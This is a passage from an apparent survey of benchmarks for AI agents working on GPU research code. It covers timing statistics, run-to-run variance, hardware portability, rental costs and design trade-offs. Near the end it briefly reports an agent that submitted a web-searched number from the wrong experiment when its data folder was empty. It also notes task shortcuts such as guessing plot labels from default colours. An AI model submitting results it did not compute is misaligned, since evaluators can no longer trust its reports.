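HPCAgent-Bench uses a statistical test to decide whether each speedup counts. Its latest version has 722 kernels, made up of 262 short loops, 179 scientific calculations and 281 machine-learning tasks. The published experiments used an earlier set of 689. Agents can write code for CPUs or GPUs in several languages.

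In the recommended setup, an agent can measure its code as often as it likes but can submit only once. The measuring tool runs the code on secret inputs and returns only a speedup. The final grade uses different secret inputs, so the agent can't tune its code to them.

In the experiments, the grader timed each answer on four inputs. It ran the baseline and the answer once each as a warm-up, then five times each for measurement, and calculated the speedup from the median times. It then applied a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all ten times from fastest to slowest and checks whether one program's times tend to come first. If the programs were equally fast, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five of the answer's times were faster than all five of the baseline's. When the test found no clear difference, the grader counted the speedup as 1.

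The test is fairly lenient. With five runs each, two equally fast programs would appear to differ about 15 percent of the time. Those false differences would usually be small, and about half would be slowdowns. The test reset only 215 of 8,764 speedups to 1, mainly because most differences were large.

### How much the agent itself varies

Precise timing doesn't make an agent's score repeatable, because the agent may write different code each time. Budanaz and colleagues gave two models the same four tasks 20 times each, with nothing changed between attempts. These are the speedups for two of the tasks at the models' default settings:

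| Task | Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.51 | 9.65 | 99.5 |
| Text search | OSS-120B | 0.85 | 2.22 | 11.2 |
| GELU, a neural-network function | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| GELU, a neural-network function | OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

On the text-search task, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes wrote the textbook algorithm, which was usually slightly slower than the baseline. In other attempts, it processed several characters at a time and split the work among CPU cores, with a median speedup of about 79x. The GELU results varied much less. Their baseline, PyTorch, already ran in parallel, which left less room for a completely different approach.

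This variation limits what a comparison between two agent setups can show. If each setup attempts n tasks once, the smallest difference in speed that the comparison can reliably detect is:

`smallest ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n)`

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log speedup across repeated attempts. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The √2 accounts for variation in both setups.

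σ was 0.41 for OSS-120B and 1.09 for Qwen3.8-27B. With 40 tasks, the formula gives smallest detectable speedups of 1.3 times and 2.0 times, so a change that made Qwen3.8-27B's code 50 percent faster could go unnoticed. Detecting a 10 percent improvement would take about 290 tasks for OSS-120B and 2,050 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the whole benchmark has only a little over a third of the latter number. Repeating the same tasks would also help. These estimates are rough because they come from only four tasks, which varied by very different amounts.

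The researchers made 48 comparisons of this kind, for example with and without an extra page of instructions. They found a significant difference in speed in 6 and showed that the speeds were about equal in 5. The other 37 were inconclusive.

### From an AMD machine to an NVIDIA machine

Budanaz and colleagues regraded programs from AMD's MI300A on NVIDIA's GH200, checking both correctness and speed. The programs were the agents' final answers to the short-loop tasks, including some for the CPU. The MI300A combines a CPU and a GPU, and the GH200 has an Arm CPU and an H100 GPU. The researchers also timed the baseline again on the GH200.

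They first set aside answers that used features specific to the original hardware. The C and Fortran programs run on the CPU. The other two languages are for GPUs: HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and Triton is a Python-based language for writing kernels. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Language | Set aside (%) | Correct among the rest (%) | Correct among all answers (%) |
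|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29 | 99 | 70 |
| Fortran | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| HIP | 25 | 95 | 71 |
| Triton | 4 | 98 | 94 |

The benchmark's headline result is that 93 to 99 percent of answers without device-specific code stayed correct on the new machine. But only about 70 percent of all C or HIP answers, including those with device-specific code, worked there. The agents had no reason to avoid device-specific features, since the instructions didn't ask for portable code and such features can make a program faster. Triton answers carried over much better than HIP ones, probably because Triton's compiler handles many of the hardware details.

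Among the regraded answers, the tasks with the largest speedups on one machine usually had the largest on the other. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.96 for C, 0.95 for Triton, 0.92 for Fortran and 0.84 for HIP. The size of the speedups changed more than their order. The average for C was 1.61 times as large on the GH200, so a typical speedup of 3 became about 4.8. The C programs made better use of the new machine's 72 CPU cores than the baseline did. The average grew by a factor of 1.16 for HIP and 1.09 for Triton.

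These results cover short loops, three open-weight models and a move in one direction. The GPU speedups are often very large because they are measured against a CPU program. A kernel that is only 5 percent faster than a good GPU baseline could easily lose its advantage on another card.

### Scoring against the hardware's limit

SOL-ExecBench addresses the baseline problem by estimating the shortest time in which the GPU could possibly finish the work. It has 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models, all for the B200. A program called SOLAR counts the arithmetic operations in each problem and the data that has to move to or from memory. Whichever takes longer sets the limit:

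`T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)`

The score also depends on an optimized baseline with time T_b. For an agent's kernel with time T_k, it is:

`score = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))`

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A correct kernel scores 0.5 if it also takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it reaches the limit. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

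A kernel's speedup over PyTorch is a poor guide to how close the kernel is to the limit. Lin and colleagues compared the two measures across all their test cases and found almost no correlation (0.10 on a logarithmic scale). If PyTorch takes 1,000 microseconds, a kernel that takes 100 is ten times as fast, but if the limit is 8, it still takes 12.5 times as long as the limit. *SOLAR* (2026) applies the same method to KernelBench and estimates that eager PyTorch takes, on average, 4.3 times as long as the limit on Level 1 and 54.6 times as long on Level 3. Doubling PyTorch's speed on a Level 3 task would therefore usually leave a lot of room for improvement, at least in theory.

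The limit also helps separate the quality of a kernel from the speed of the machine. A kernel that has to move 1.6 gigabytes of data has a limit of 0.2 milliseconds on a B200, which can move 8 terabytes per second, and 0.48 milliseconds on an H100, which can move 3.35. If the kernel takes 0.4 milliseconds on the B200 and 0.6 on the H100, it is faster on the B200 but makes better use of the H100's bandwidth.

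But the limit is an estimate that depends on several assumptions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) explains that a kernel using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers can beat a limit calculated for 32-bit ones. A limit may also be impossible to reach if it assumes that the chip can store more data than it can. SOLAR uses only the size of the inputs, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on their values, such as skipping zeros. When a kernel beats the limit, Lin and colleagues check both the kernel and the estimate for mistakes.

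The score also depends on a software baseline, which NVIDIA hasn't released and may replace with a faster one. In the earlier example, a kernel that took 75 microseconds scored 0.67. If a new baseline took 80 microseconds instead of 100, the same kernel would score 0.55. Anyone comparing results over time would need the measured times and the estimated limits as well as the scores.

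## What does it cost to run and rerun a GPU benchmark?

Comparing five agents on 50 research tasks can cost about $18,000 in rented GPU time at late-2026 prices. Model usage, task construction and grading cost extra. Many benchmark designers reduce the cost by running each agent only once per task, or by using fewer and smaller tasks.

### A budget for an invented benchmark

The cost of the GPUs is a product of five numbers, so doubling any of them doubles it:

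`GPU cost = tasks × repeats × agents × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour`

`total cost = GPU cost + model usage + construction + grading`

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, five agents attempt each task three times, and each attempt uses one H100 for 8 hours:

`50 × 3 × 5 × 8 = 6,000 GPU-hours`

A single H100 would need 250 days for this, and eight would need a month. At $2.95 an hour, the GPU time costs $17,700.

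Testing each additional agent adds 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $3,500. The designer pays to build the benchmark only once, but that can also take a lot of GPU time. Running a reference solution five times on every task, to measure how much correct results vary, would add 2,000 GPU-hours, or $5,900.

### What an H100 costs to rent

The price of $2.95 comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gives rates for 28 November. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind the figure, but it is in line with other prices from that autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two for mid-October. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives the list price at Massed Compute, a GPU rental company:

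| H100 price in autumn 2026 | Per hour | Cost of 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Massed Compute's list price, 8 October | $2.73 | $16,380 |
| Completed rentals, 16 October | $2.74 | $16,440 |
| Median advertised rate, 12–18 October | $3.53 | $21,180 |
| Implied rental price, 28 November | $2.95 | $17,700 |

H100s became more expensive to rent over these months. The price of completed rentals rose 4.6 percent in the 30 days before 16 October, which implies a price of about $2.62 in mid-September. The late-November price is 13 percent higher than that, although it may come from a different index. Prices for other GPUs can move faster. In the week to 28 November, the H200's price rose 14.7 percent and the B300's fell 5.7 percent.

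The hourly price depends more on the type of GPU than on the month. Mills lists an A100 at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour, half the price of an H100. A B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November and a B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes. The invented benchmark would cost $57,120 on B200s if every run still took 8 hours, though a faster GPU should finish some of them sooner.

Prices can also differ widely between sources. The H200 was $3.62 on Massed Compute's list in early October but $6.88 in the late-November figures. Publishing a benchmark's GPU-hours, and not just its total cost in dollars, lets readers calculate the cost at the price they would pay.

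### RECLAIM's budget and results

RECLAIM, the benchmark in which an installer removed an agent's GPU support without an error, shows such a budget in practice. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result for the agent to reproduce, usually from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. For example, one paper reports 79.42 percent accuracy on a set of satellite images, and the agent has to run the experiment itself and get that number, within a tolerance.

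The papers fall into three groups. For "Run" papers, the original researchers released their code, data and trained model. "Retrain" papers come without the trained model, so the agent has to train it. "Reimplement" papers come without code, so the agent has to write the code and train the model.

Each paper has a limit on GPU time based on an estimate of what its experiment needs. The limit is 8 H100-hours for 59 papers, 32 for 29 papers and 96 for the other 12. The agent reserves GPUs on demand. Time in the queue doesn't count toward the limit, but all the time the agent holds a GPU does, including while the model is generating its next step.

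Four agents attempted each paper once. The costs per run in this table are calculated from the study's totals:

| Agent | Run papers reproduced, of 34 | Retrain, of 33 | Reimplement, of 33 | GPU cost per run | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 | $13.51 | $0.15 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | $11.24 | $7.32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 | $8.06 | $2.39 |
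| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | $5.34 | $0.83 |

In total, the agents reproduced 73 of 400 results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did significantly better on Run papers than on Reimplement papers, but the gap between its Run and Retrain scores could be due to chance.

The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another 24 runs failed at building or installing software. Agents used the original researchers' entry point in 58 of the 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs that the study classified. Small-scale smoke tests were a weaker sign of success, appearing in 62 percent of the successful runs and 49 percent of the failed ones.

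The whole evaluation cost $4,835, excluding grading. GPU time, at an assumed price of $2 per hour, made up 78 percent of that. At the late-November price of $2.95, the total would have been about $6,600.

The bill was this low because the agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available. Using every hour would have cost about $30,000 at the November price. Even on papers with an 8-hour limit, agents used just over a third of their time on average. If the agents in the invented benchmark did the same, they would use about 2,100 GPU-hours instead of 6,000, and the GPU bill would fall to about $6,100. The designer would still have to budget for agents that use the full limit.

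On the 12 papers with the highest GPU time limit, the agents used only 6.2 percent of the time they were allowed, but they weren't being efficient, since they reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are also harder, since more of them require a full training run. Raising the limits would probably not have helped, because most failed runs ended with GPU time left.

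The researchers left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM because of cost, so it doesn't show what the leading models can do.

### Seven tasks on one A100

A benchmark is cheaper to repeat if each run is short. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) has seven tasks with time limits of 40 to 120 minutes on one A100. The tasks include predicting the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character, classifying small images and forecasting temperatures in electrical transformers. The agent gets a simple training script and has to produce a better model. It can't use the internet or install packages, and in six of the seven tasks it can't start from a pretrained model.

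One pass through all seven tasks takes at most 7 hours. Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times each, so the full study needed at most 245 GPU-hours. At $1.38 an hour, that would cost about $340, excluding model usage.

With five runs per task, the researchers could report an average, a standard deviation and the share of runs that produced a valid score. Agents from the leading companies did better than open-weight ones, and the agents differed in how reliably they finished and how well they ran several experiments at once. But the short time limits restrict what the tasks can cover. In the image-segmentation task, the agent is allowed to start from a trained model because training a competitive one from scratch would take too long. An agent that does well on these tasks may still struggle with a research repository that needs days of training.

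Two earlier benchmarks allowed much longer runs. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and RE-Bench, from the evaluation organization METR, has seven open-ended research tasks. Kampa and colleagues give time limits of 24 hours for MLE-bench and 8 hours for RE-Bench. If every run used one GPU for its full limit, these would be the costs for one agent to try each task once:

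| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit per run | GPU-hours for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | 1,800 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | 56 |
| 1GC-7RC | 7 | 40 to 120 minutes | 7 |
| RECLAIM | 100 | 8 to 96 GPU-hours | 2,552 |

A single pass through MLE-bench could therefore take seven times as much GPU time as the whole 1GC-7RC study.

### When model usage costs more

For short tasks, model usage can cost more than GPU time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 14.3 minutes per task in SWE-GPU-Bench, including grading. For the 378 tasks in the main set, that comes to about 90 GPU-hours, or at most $265 at the H100 price. The agent averaged 2.4 million tokens per task, or about 920 million in total.

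The price of those tokens depends heavily on caching. An agent resends its whole history to the model at each step, so most of its input is repeated, and many providers charge much less for repeated input. At the rates Salunkhe and colleagues list for Muse Spark 1.2, 920 million tokens would cost about $1,160 with no caching and $160 if all the input were cached. GPT-6 Astra's rates may differ.

A slow model also occupies the GPU for longer. Chen and colleagues report an average of 11.3 minutes per task for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the GPU stays reserved throughout, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 3.5 times as much GPU time to attempt the same tasks. Part of that difference depends on how busy each model's servers were, so the cost could be different on another day.

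### Construction and grading

Chen and colleagues say the most compute-intensive part of building SWE-GPU-Bench was having an agent work out the setup and test commands for every candidate task. The GPU time needed to produce the 417 finished tasks therefore includes time spent on candidates that the researchers later rejected.

RECLAIM needed more human work. An agent first examined 1,000 papers, then the researchers checked 200 by hand and kept 100. They also had to set limits on GPU time. Only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to read the GPU time directly, so the researchers estimated it for the rest from the details of the experiments.

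How much compute grading takes depends on whether the grader runs the code again. In SWE-GPU-Bench, setting up a container, compiling the agent's change and running the tests takes four to five minutes per task. RECLAIM's grader, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs and can recalculate a score from saved output, but never repeats the experiment. This saves GPU time but makes the grade depend on the records the run left behind. Three people also graded all 396 runs that started, one person per run, and the model's judgments of which results were reproduced agreed with theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

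Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an even larger grading problem in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent receives a description of what was known and what remained puzzling, then has to plan a study, run it and write a report. Seventy of the tasks have no target number, so a grader has to judge the quality of the work. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

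Having people read all 800 runs would have cost too much, so three experts labeled 50 of them and an agent labeled all 800 by inspecting the code, logs and data as well as the final report. On those 50, the agent's labels agreed well with the experts' (kappa was 0.75 for specific types of failure). A single call to a language model that saw only the transcript was cheaper but less accurate, with a kappa of 0.53. The researchers found 45 types of failure and concluded that the tested agents' main weakness was failing to check their conclusions against their own results.

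### Sharing a GPU between runs

An agent often leaves its GPU idle while it reads files, installs packages or waits for the model, so running several agents on one GPU can save money. But sharing a GPU can also change the agents' scores. One agent's training run might fill the GPU's memory and make another agent's script crash. If two runs compete for the same cores, both train more slowly, and an agent with a 40-minute limit may finish only half as many experiments as it would alone. Speed measurements become unreliable, and a language model running on the GPU may give different answers.

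Fei and colleagues gave each run a fresh sandbox, which keeps the files separate but wouldn't stop two runs from competing for a GPU if they shared one. A benchmark that shares GPUs should record which runs overlapped, because results may change when a rerun shares its GPU with different runs.

Sharing a GPU within a single run is less of a problem. Kampa and colleagues encourage agents to train several models at once on the same A100. If those models slow one another down, the lower score reflects the agent's own planning.

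### Who could rerun each benchmark

The hardware in published benchmarks ranges from consumer cards to three separate clusters:

| Benchmark | Hardware | Who could rerun it |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchEnvBench | Two RTX 4090s | Anyone with a workstation that holds two consumer cards |
| DeployBench | One L4 for each GPU task | Anyone who can rent a cloud machine without a driver installed |
| 1GC-7RC | One A100 with 80 GB | Most research groups |
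| SWE-GPU-Bench | One A100 or H100, depending on the task | A group that can rent both types |
| RECLAIM | GH200s | A group with access to a suitable supercomputer or cloud service |
| SOL-ExecBench | B200s with a locked clock speed | A group with administrator rights on a B200 |
| HPCAgent-Bench's distributed tasks | 16 AMD MI300As in four machines | Mainly supercomputing centers |
| CommBench | Eight B300s, plus groups of GH200 and AMD MI325X machines | Very few groups outside large companies and supercomputing centers |

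Access to hardware can be a bigger obstacle than price. Eight B300s would cost about $87 an hour at the late-November rate, so a group could afford a short test if it found a provider with all eight in one machine. But a full rerun of CommBench also requires the other two systems and their networks.

RECLAIM ran on DeltaAI, a publicly funded American supercomputer with Arm processors. Another group could rent ordinary H100s instead, but most of those come with x86 processors. Packages that had no prebuilt version for Arm might then install without trouble, which would make some papers easier to reproduce.

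### Why designers choose single runs

With a fixed budget, running more tasks means repeating each one fewer times. For example, if each run takes 8 H100-hours, $5,000 of GPU time pays for about 42 runs for each of five agents.

Suppose also that an agent passes half of all possible tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Its true average is 50 percent, and the benchmark's tasks are a random sample. The measured score would typically be off by this much:

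| How the designer spends the runs | Typical error in the average score |
|---|---|
| 42 tasks, one run each | 8 percentage points |
| 14 tasks, three runs each | 12 percentage points |
| 8 tasks, five runs each | 15 percentage points |

With few tasks, the designer may happen to choose mostly easy or mostly hard ones, and repeating them doesn't correct for that. Running many tasks once each is therefore a reasonable way to estimate an agent's overall ability. This advantage mostly disappears when comparing two agents on those particular tasks, because the only error then comes from random variation between runs, and it is about the same for all three designs.

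A single run can't show whether a particular failure would happen again. In RECLAIM, 76 runs used the right method but got a number outside the accepted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these were mistakes by the agent and how many were due to random seeds or different hardware. Repeating all 400 runs twice more would have brought the total cost to about $14,500. The HPCAgent-Bench experiments showed that single runs can miss even large differences in code speed.

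Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that running each of the 100 experiments once would take about 1,150 H100-hours, or $3,400 at the November price. They say they didn't try it because someone would have had to set up all 100 by hand and confirm what the original researchers had done.

### When a GPU is no longer available

Old scores become hard to compare with new ones if rental companies stop offering the GPU that a benchmark used. When a benchmark has a time limit, a faster GPU could raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. In 1GC-7RC, for example, an agent that moves from an A100 to an H100 can do more training in the same 40 minutes. Maintainers may also have to remeasure reference times and accepted ranges of accuracy, and tasks whose code was written for one generation of GPU may not run at all on another.

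A fair comparison on the new hardware requires retesting the old agents. Adding a sixth agent to the invented benchmark costs about $3,500 on H100s. If only B200s were available, the designer would have to run all six agents on them. Even if each run took half as long, that would take 3,600 GPU-hours and cost about $34,000.

Some of the old agents may be unavailable by then, as Chen and colleagues found when they revised SWE-GPU-Bench. Open-weight models avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy and has the hardware to run it.

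RECLAIM makes it somewhat easier to change hardware by measuring its limits in H100-hours. Its software multiplies the time on each GPU by a conversion factor, which was 1 for the GH200s in the study. Another group could set a different factor for a faster or slower GPU. But a single factor can't be right for every paper, because a new GPU may speed up arithmetic much more than memory access.

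## How have benchmark designers coped, and what does each choice give up?

Designers have mostly made GPU research code testable by removing part of the problem, such as the GPU, the installation, the full experiment or even the need to run the code. Each choice makes tests cheaper or easier to repeat, but they then cover less of what an agent would face with a real repository. Many benchmarks remove several of these parts at once.

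### Keeping tasks on CPUs

*SUPER* (Bogin and colleagues, 2024) asks agents to set up and run experiments from little-known research repositories. In a typical task, the agent trains a small language model on a new dataset and reports a score. None of the 45 main tasks needs a GPU, and each takes at most ten minutes of computing. Running a task cost two or three cents, not counting model usage.

A CPU task has no driver, CUDA version or GPU type to match, but it can create work that a researcher with a GPU would never have to do. Many repositories assume a GPU is present, so the agent has to find and remove calls such as `.cuda()`. The researchers split the main tasks into 152 smaller problems, about 7 percent of which involved making GPU code run on a CPU. Agents solved 73 percent of these GPU-to-CPU problems, compared with 54 percent of the problems that involved dependencies.

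GSO's released tasks, in which agents try to speed up existing software, also run on CPUs. CPU machines are cheap to rent, which made it more practical to recheck GSO's official solutions on four types of machine. But neither benchmark tests whether an agent can compile a CUDA kernel, fit a model into GPU memory or get several GPUs to communicate.

### How CORE-Bench handled its GPU tasks

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks agents to rerun the code of 90 published papers and answer questions about the output. It kept some tasks that needed a GPU and ran them all on rented Azure machines with the same modest card, an NVIDIA T4. The other tasks ran on machines without a GPU. Every attempt started on a fresh virtual machine.

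The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code together with an environment that runs it. The code had to finish within 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware and work on the benchmark team's own machines. The team reproduced each paper three times and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, partly because the team rejected papers with unstable results. One rejected program gave a probability of 0.42 on its first run and 0.78 on its second.

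The T4 has 16 gigabytes of memory and a compute capability of 7.5, so the benchmark couldn't include a repository that needs an 80-gigabyte card or has kernels built for `sm_90a`. But rental companies still offered T4s two years later, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of machine for an updated version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

Even with the same type of GPU, differences in software could change the results. Nadgir and colleagues found a question whose answer changed when an agent used Python 3.12 and newer libraries instead of the original Python 3.6. An agent could therefore install a working environment, run the right script and still have its answer marked wrong.

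### Giving the agent a prepared environment

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) installs the software before the agent starts, as SWE-GPU-Bench does. It uses five papers from major AI conferences in 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its repository, leaving the data, the older methods and the grading code. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. Each task runs on one GPU for up to 24 hours.

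The designers prepared the environments mainly because a missing library or a dependency conflict could make an agent that is good at research look bad at it. To check the environments, they put the withheld methods back and got scores close to those in the papers. An agent's low score therefore can't be explained by a repository that never worked.

An agent using GPT-5 beat the best older method in only 1 of 15 runs. To find out whether it lacked ideas or had trouble carrying them out, the researchers gave it a short description of each withheld method. In a task on reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), the agent's plan described the method correctly. But its code for generating extra training data never produced any, and the program scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method. This experiment would have been much harder to interpret if the agent had also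 had to install everything.

To build the benchmark, the researchers started with 1,387 papers and kept only those that met their requirements, including a limit of 24 gigabytes of GPU memory for the experiments. The benchmark therefore leaves out large-scale training as well as installation.

### Substituting compatible versions

Sometimes nobody recorded the original software versions. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built 75 tasks for *ARE-bench* from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. Each task starts mid-project, with the researcher's next request and the files as they were at that moment. Eight tasks need GPUs.

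In one of these, a researcher was training a model that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene. One part of the loss was stuck at zero, and each training step took about 28 seconds. The agent has to repair the code and resume training while keeping to the paper's method. The benchmark supplies Python 3.12, PyTorch 2.8.0 and CUDA 12.8. According to the task description, some versions are compatible replacements because the originals are unknown.

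Replacing an old package lets other people rerun a task that would otherwise be lost, but it may change the problem. If the old package had caused part of the slowdown, the replacement could have fixed it before the agent started. The replacement could also introduce a fault that the researcher never had. The benchmark's environment check installs and imports the packages, which wouldn't reveal every such difference.

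The hardware is also uncertain. *ARE-bench* listed how many GPUs each group of tasks used, from one to four, but had not yet verified the GPU models.

### Shrinking the experiment

A benchmark can keep the GPU and run only a small part of the experiment, as DeployBench does. In the hypothetical benchmark with 50 tasks and five agents, shortening each attempt from 8 hours to 40 minutes would cut the GPU bill from $17,700 to $1,475.

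Bogin and colleagues also shrink their CPU tasks, for example by telling the agent to load only the first ten examples or train for one epoch. They argue that this doesn't make the tasks easier, because the agent has to find where the repository loads its data and change the right setting. The argument is good if the benchmark is meant to test setup and code reading, but a run on ten examples can't show whether the full experiment would run out of memory or reach the published accuracy.

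A short run can also miss a later crash. For another 604 tasks, which a language model generated, *SUPER* counts an attempt as successful if the script runs for a minimum time without an error. The researchers tested this rule on problems with known answers, where it agreed with the accuracy score in only 69 percent of cases. Some scripts ran long enough to pass and then failed because of a wrong setting.

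In *SUPER*'s main tasks, the agent's answer has to be within 0.01 of the result from an expert's equally short run. This comparison can catch a wrong dataset or setting, even though neither run is long enough to train a useful model.

### Grading code without running it

PaperBench asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing the code themselves. According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, a task requires a 24-gigabyte GPU, 12 hours and about $466. A cheaper variant, Code-Dev, grades the code without running it. Grading then needs no GPU, so differences in drivers or machine speed can't change the grade, but Code-Dev doesn't check whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

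A high score on Code-Dev is weak evidence that the experiments would work, because hangs, memory shortages and wrong numerical results are easy to miss when reading code. According to Lin, Ren and colleagues, Qwen reports a score of 93.0 percent for its model Qwen3.8-Max on Code-Dev. In *ARE-bench*, the same model met all the requirements for running experiments in only 50.5 percent of the relevant tasks. The two benchmarks have different tasks and grading rules, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure what Code-Dev leaves out.

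Reading the code can also catch mistakes that a short test run would miss. In the photograph-matching task, two attempts got training going again, with a nonzero loss and changing model weights, so both would have passed a short test run. One met all 20 of the grader's requirements, and the other met 16. The second had changed how the program labeled overlapping regions and calculated two parts of the loss, so it was no longer training the model in the paper.

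### Running every submission on one hosted machine

GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, runs competitions in which participants upload kernels and a central service checks and times them. FlashInfer-Bench, which takes its kernel tasks from real language-model servers, also keeps a central leaderboard. Everyone's code runs on the same type of GPU with the same timing program, and people without that GPU can still take part.

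This removes a large source of disagreement, since the KernelBench experiments showed that the same kernels can score differently on different GPUs.

But the winning kernel may be the best only on the organizers' GPU. People who own the same card can test their code as often as they like, while others have to wait for the shared service. If the organizers update the driver or move to another cloud provider, old and new times may no longer be comparable. They can check for this by regularly timing the same reference kernel and publishing the results.

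### Releasing recorded measurements

Researchers who can't afford to repeat a GPU experiment can still check its analysis if the measurements are public, as they are for HPCAgent-Bench. They can recalculate the averages, try another statistical test or look for unusual runs.

Logs of agents' actions can also help designers find flaws in a benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of successful and failed attempts at CORE-Bench's 45 hardest test tasks. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both. In one task with a shortcut, an agent could guess the label of a blue line in a graph from the plotting library's default colors. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough for anyone to notice these problems.

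Logs weren't enough to answer every question. Several agents gave the "wrong" answer to one task without making any visible mistake. The original team had run the paper's code three times and got the same answer each time, but Nadgir and colleagues ran it twice more and found that the answer could change. Researchers also can't use recorded data to find out how a new agent would perform, or to correct a time measured on a GPU that had slowed down.

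### Do prepared environments make agents look better than they are?

Supporters of prepared environments want to know what an agent can do once the software works. If half of all attempts fail during installation, those attempts reveal little about the agents' research ability, and the evaluators still have to pay for the GPU. The *ResearchGym* experiment with hints is a good example of what a prepared environment makes possible.

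The argument for using raw repositories is that setup is a large part of the work. Bogin and colleagues cite a study in which both beginners and experienced researchers found setting up the code the hardest part of reproducing an experiment. Nadgir and colleagues had five data scientists reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The participants said the agent helped with environment setup in all 25 sessions that used it, more often than with any other kind of work. They were co-authors of the study, which may have affected their ratings. Still, a benchmark with a prepared environment would have missed most of this help with setup.

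CORE-Bench can test the disagreement because it uses the same papers with and without a prepared environment. At the medium level, the agent gets a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a working container. At the hard level, it gets only the README and has to install the software itself. Siegel and colleagues tested two agent programs, AutoGPT and their own CORE-Agent, each with two models:

| Agent | With a Dockerfile (%) | README only (%) |
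|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (GPT-4o) | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| AutoGPT (GPT-4o) | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| CORE-Agent (GPT-4o mini) | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| AutoGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Of the two middle-ranked agents, AutoGPT with GPT-4o scored higher with a Dockerfile, and CORE-Agent with GPT-4o mini scored higher without one. Someone who looked only at the scores with a Dockerfile would pick the wrong agent of the two for raw repositories.

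AutoGPT's five-point lead with a Dockerfile could be chance, because it attempted each of the 45 test papers only once. It may have fallen behind on raw repositories because it tended to install packages one at a time as errors appeared, while CORE-Agent had instructions to work out the dependencies first.

*ARE-bench* has a similar but weaker example. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first of seven models on the parts of tasks that involve data and environments, but fourth on the parts that involve writing code. Only 20 tasks test data and environments, and it led on those by only one task.

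Newer agents can handle many raw repositories. On CORE-Bench v1.1, which also supplies only a README, the best agent solved all 39 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 97.4 percent of them but only 51.0 percent of DeployBench's tasks. It ran in different agent software on the two benchmarks, and their repositories were very different. CORE-Bench selects code that already works on CodeOcean and runs with a simple command, while DeployBench starts its GPU tasks without a driver.

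A prepared environment is therefore a reasonable way to test research or coding skill, but its scores shouldn't be used to predict success with raw repositories. The most informative design runs the same tasks with and without the prepared environment, as CORE-Bench does. This costs more, but the difference between the two scores shows how much having to do the setup lowers each agent's score.

### Was it the agent or the machine?

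Even with a raw repository, a run can fail because of the test system rather than the repository or the agent. Nadgir and colleagues describe six attempts at a CORE-Bench task that uses PyTorch. The test system had put the files in a folder with such a long path that PyTorch's data loader could crash. In some attempts, the links to the data also pointed to a folder from another agent's run.

Four of the attempts got around these faults and passed. In another, the agent found an empty data folder, searched the web for the result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In the last, the agent fixed the crash and calculated the right answer, but time ran out before the system collected it. The agents were partly responsible for both failures, since other agents recovered, but the test system created the obstacles.

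Running a reference solution can expose such faults. It has to use the same machine, folders, container image and limits as the agent. In a folder with a shorter path, the reference solution would have worked and the problem would have stayed hidden. A designer can do this in four steps:

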